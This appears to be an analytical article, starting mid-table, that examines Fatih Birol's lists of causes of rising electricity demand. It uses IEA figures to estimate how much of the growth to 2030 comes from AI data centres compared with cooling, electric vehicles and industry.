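| October 2024 | Post on the day of the outlook | electric vehicles, air conditioners, chips, AI |
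| December 2024 | IEA conference in Paris | air conditioners, electric transport, data centres |
| Probably 2025 | Seminar at a Swedish academy | AI and data centres, electric cars and trucks, air conditioning |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum in Davos | AI, air conditioners, electric vehicles |
| September 2026 | Export summit in Istanbul | AI and data centres, electric vehicles, air conditioning |
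| Mid-November 2026 | Guardian interview at the COP31 climate summit | electric transport, AI data centres, air conditioning |
| Late November 2026 | New York Times interview | data centres, electric vehicles, air conditioning |

The order in which Birol lists the causes indicates little about their size. At the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), he called AI "number one" and electric cars and trucks "number two", but described the third cause, air conditioning, as the strongest. IVA's account, *Europe's role in the "Age of Electricity"*, is undated, but it treats 2024 as the latest complete year and gives a forecast for 2026, so he probably spoke in 2025.

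In Davos on 20 January 2026, Birol said that "in addition to the traditional drivers, three new factors are pushing consumption". According to Zeynalova (2026), in *IEA's Birol names new drivers of electricity demand*, he listed AI first, then air conditioners and electric vehicles. Arab News' *'The age of electricity'* (2026), which covers the same panel, lists electric vehicles before air conditioning. Journalists evidently reorder these lists, and the ones from Istanbul and the two November interviews are all paraphrases.

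Still, Birol was giving AI more attention. He told the Istanbul summit "no electricity, no AI" and said that a medium-sized data centre uses as much electricity as a city of 100,000 households, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Kaya (2026), in *IEA Başkanı Fatih Birol*, reports that he also compared data centres' energy needs to the consumption of very large countries.

Birol had also begun to describe AI as a source of investment in energy, and in April 2026 he called it an "energy taker" that was also becoming an "energy maker". The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives some support for this. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and data centre operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. However, conditional agreements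 do not guarantee that the reactors will be built, and buying clean power does not reduce the amount a data centre uses.

Birol did not name industry in any of these lists, including the two from 2024, but his agency does. *Electricity 2026*, the IEA's yearly report on the electricity market, attributes growth to "industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres". *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the release for the IEA's July update, uses the same order.

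Leaving out industry makes AI's share of demand growth look much larger. In the 2025 Base Case, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres together add about 2,020 TWh by 2030, only around 30% of the growth in world demand. Data centres account for a quarter of those 2,020 TWh. Someone who heard only Birol's three causes could easily conclude that AI was behind a quarter of all the growth, about three times the actual share for all data centres.

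The best defence of Birol's list is that he called the causes "new". He was explaining why demand had started to grow faster, and factories have been adding to it all along. The IEA expects global demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year to 2030, compared with 700 TWh a year over the previous decade. On a rough calculation from the Base Case, the three causes could explain up to half of the extra 400 TWh a year, and data centres alone about a sixth. His list therefore explains the acceleration fairly well, but it is a poor guide to where most of the additional electricity goes. Air conditioning is also odd to call new, since it was already the third-largest source of growth in the decade to 2024.

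The New York Times interview further blurred the distinction between electrification and rising electricity demand. Friedman (2026), in *Climate Talks Imploded, but the 'Age of Electricity' Rolls On*, reports the three causes as drivers of "electrification", even though data centres replace hardly any fuel.

### Data centres grew by 17% in 2025

Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly to train and run AI models on specialised chips, rose by 50%.

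Data centres' electricity use rose from about 415 TWh to 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 70 TWh. World demand grew by 3%, or about 820 TWh, to 28,200 TWh. Data centres therefore accounted for between 8% and 9% of the growth, almost exactly the share that the IEA had projected for the rest of the decade.

The slowdown from 2024 is even better evidence for Birol's original claim. Annual growth in world demand fell by about 280 TWh, from nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, even though data centres were booming. That fall was four times the entire increase in data centres' electricity demand. The IEA attributes the slowdown to milder weather and to weaker industry and manufacturing in some regions. In India, demand grew by 5.8% in the first four months of 2025, but an early monsoon then reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation, and growth for the full year was only 1.4%.

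The agency also says that the 17% rise matched its projections, but the match is weaker evidence of their accuracy because the 2025 figure is itself a modelled estimate. The agency's satellite tracking provides a partial check. It shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, so construction was clearly fast.

Electricity demand seems to have grown less than expected in 2026. In July the IEA forecast growth of 3.6% for the year and 3.8% for 2027. In late November Birol told Friedman that electricity demand had risen by about 3% in 2026 while total energy demand stayed flat. If data centres' electricity use again grew by 14% to 17%, they accounted for 8% to 10% of the increase in electricity demand.

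"We have never seen such a thing," Birol said of the growth in electricity demand. But the IEA's own figure of 3% is lower than the 4.4% that *Electricity 2026* gives for 2024, and only a little above the average of 2.8% a year over the previous decade. The year 2026 was unusual because electricity use kept rising when total energy use did not.

### Data centres' share of growth to 2030

In April 2026 the IEA updated its central projection in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Data centres' consumption now rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, compared with 945 TWh in the 2025 report. *Electricity 2026* has world demand rising from 28,200 TWh to 33,600 TWh over the same period. Dividing one increase by the other gives the data centres' share of growth:

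(950 − 485) ÷ (33,600 − 28,200) = 465 ÷ 5,400 ≈ 9%

If data centres' consumption grew by twice as much and all other demand stayed the same, the share would be:

930 ÷ (5,400 + 465) ≈ 16%

Both percentages are calculated from the IEA's totals, and the IEA did not publish either. The July update raised the figure for world demand in 2025 to 28,600 TWh. If the 2030 total stays at 33,600 TWh, demand grows by 5,000 TWh between 2025 and 2030, and the first percentage is still about 9%.

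In the second calculation, data centres would use about 1,415 TWh in 2030, more than in Lift-Off, the IEA's high-growth case from 2025. To reach that level, their consumption would have to grow by 24% a year for five years, compared with 17% in 2025. Even then, other uses would account for five-sixths of the growth in world electricity demand.

Estimates from outside the IEA could change data centres' share of growth in world electricity demand more than these revisions do. S&P Global's estimate of data centres' electricity use in 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's. If their use grew from that level at the IEA's pace, they would add around 740 TWh by 2030, or about 14% of world growth. Excluding cryptocurrency mining, which S&P counts, could lower the share to about 10%.

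IEA 4E found projections of data centres' electricity consumption in 2030 ranging from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. The 2025 data make both extremes very hard to believe, because consumption would have to fall by more than half to reach the lowest projection or grow by about 75% a year to reach the highest.

*Electricity 2026* also shows how much the ranking of causes depends on the categories. It counts data centres in the buildings sector, along with homes, shops and offices, which makes buildings the largest source of growth to 2030, at 49%. Transport contributes a little over 10%, leaving at most about 40% for industry, farming and everything else. Within buildings, cooling, data centres and heat pumps account for almost half of the growth, or about 1,300 TWh. If data centres add 465 TWh of that, cooling and heat pumps together add more than 800 TWh.

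### Why growth could be limited before 2030 and faster afterwards

The projection for 2030 barely changed even though five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. The IEA thought shortages would stop them from building much faster. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, was in short supply, and the agency expected this to last until at least the end of 2027. When the supply of a component is fixed, some of the extra spending raises its price.

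Electrical equipment was scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and transformers were also harder to get. Projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections worldwide, though that total included wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Local opposition was growing. Companies could no longer pay for all their data centres themselves and needed investors, who might lose interest if AI earned less than hoped.

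Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The load of an AI data centre swings so quickly that reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects. The IEA estimated that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power might supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

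The projection for AI-focused data centres depends heavily on these limits. Their electricity consumption grew by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to grow by only about 25% a year after that, tripling by 2030. At 50% a year, it would reach more than seven times its 2025 level. This is probably the weakest point in the case for a small share, because the IEA assumes that shortages will halve the growth rate even though companies are spending heavily to end them.

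Electricity demand after 2030 also depends on how people use AI. In recent years, the electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Such queries alone are therefore very unlikely to overwhelm the world's grids.

Generating video, reasoning at length or running an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose a simple query uses one unit of electricity today and efficiency improves tenfold by next year. The query will then use a tenth of a unit, but an agent's task that needs 1,000 times as much will use 100 units. A user who switches from asking questions to running agents would use much more electricity despite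 the better efficiency.

Generating video uses a lot of electricity even by this standard. The IEA's 2025 estimate for AI video works out at roughly 1.75 kilowatt-hours per minute of footage, as much as a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour and three-quarters. The agency expects investment to eventually ease the shortages of chips and equipment. If people are using agents and video on a large scale by then, data centres' consumption could rise well above the central projection.

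### Effects beyond data centres

Birol's comparison leaves out how AI can change energy use outside data centres. If AI makes economies grow faster, people will buy more goods and travel more, which the IEA estimated could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. Even 1% of the energy that reaches homes, factories and vehicles is about 1,200 TWh, more than data centres are projected to use in 2030. Much of the increase would be fuel, so only part of it would add to electricity demand.

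AI could also bring savings of a similar size. The IEA thinks that established uses of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. Wide adoption is far from certain, because many energy companies lack the staff and the data. The agency also found that energy policy and technology would affect demand much more than any economic boost from AI.

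Investors seem to agree that AI's direct electricity demand is small globally. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no sign that energy companies had benefited in general, but makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment and some nuclear companies became more closely tied to AI. This evidence is indirect, because many energy companies sell oil and gas and would gain little from data centres anyway.

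### Cooling, electric cars and the war in Iran

Cooling still adds more to electricity demand than data centres do. According to HVAC&R News' *Global cooling market on the rise*, the IEA put electricity use for space cooling at more than 2,900 TWh in 2025, six times the consumption of data centres. It could exceed 4,500 TWh by 2035, an increase of about 160 TWh a year. Data centres are projected to add about 93 TWh a year to 2030. The cooling figures include fans and district cooling, which pipes chilled water to several buildings, so part of the gap is due to a broad definition of cooling.

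The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that demand for cooling was set to overtake demand for heating in 2026. Over the next decade, cooling would account for 40% of the rise in "useful energy", meaning the warmth, movement or cooling that people get after losses. This 40% is not a share of electricity growth. An air conditioner can remove about three units of heat from a room for each unit of electricity, so cooling looks much larger when measured as useful energy than when measured by the electricity it uses.

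Evans also reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite what the IEA called the "largest energy shock in history". The war in Iran had disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily cut off nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. The year before, the IEA had attributed less than 10% of demand growth to data centres.

Birol told Carbon Brief that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. Car sales are the best evidence for this. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026), bdnews24's account of the Guardian interview, reports that electric car sales outside China had risen by 60% over nine months. Birol's figure for electric vehicles' share of new cars rose from a quarter in Davos to 30% in Istanbul and a third at COP31. So the war was boosting electric car sales while Birol was putting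 AI first in his lists of causes of rising electricity demand.

The crisis raised electricity use in some countries but lowered it in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas and had to save fuel.

Some of the claims from COP31 are too strong. Harvey's article reports Birol as saying that fossil fuels are no longer the dominant energy source, but bdnews24's account of the interview says they still meet about three-quarters of the world's energy needs. The article also says electricity generation will grow more than twice as much over the next decade as over the last, but the figures behind this, 12,000 gigawatts against 5,000, are for generating capacity. Output grows more slowly than capacity because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. The IEA expects yearly growth in demand to 2030 to be only about 50% higher than in the previous decade.

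The summit failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Birol told Friedman that this would make little difference, because about 80 countries had informally endorsed the goal and existing national commitments would bring the share to 32.2%, a figure that assumes governments keep those commitments. *Electricity 2026* puts the share at 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2030, so reaching even 32.2% would require a rise of about eight percentage points between 2030 and 2035.
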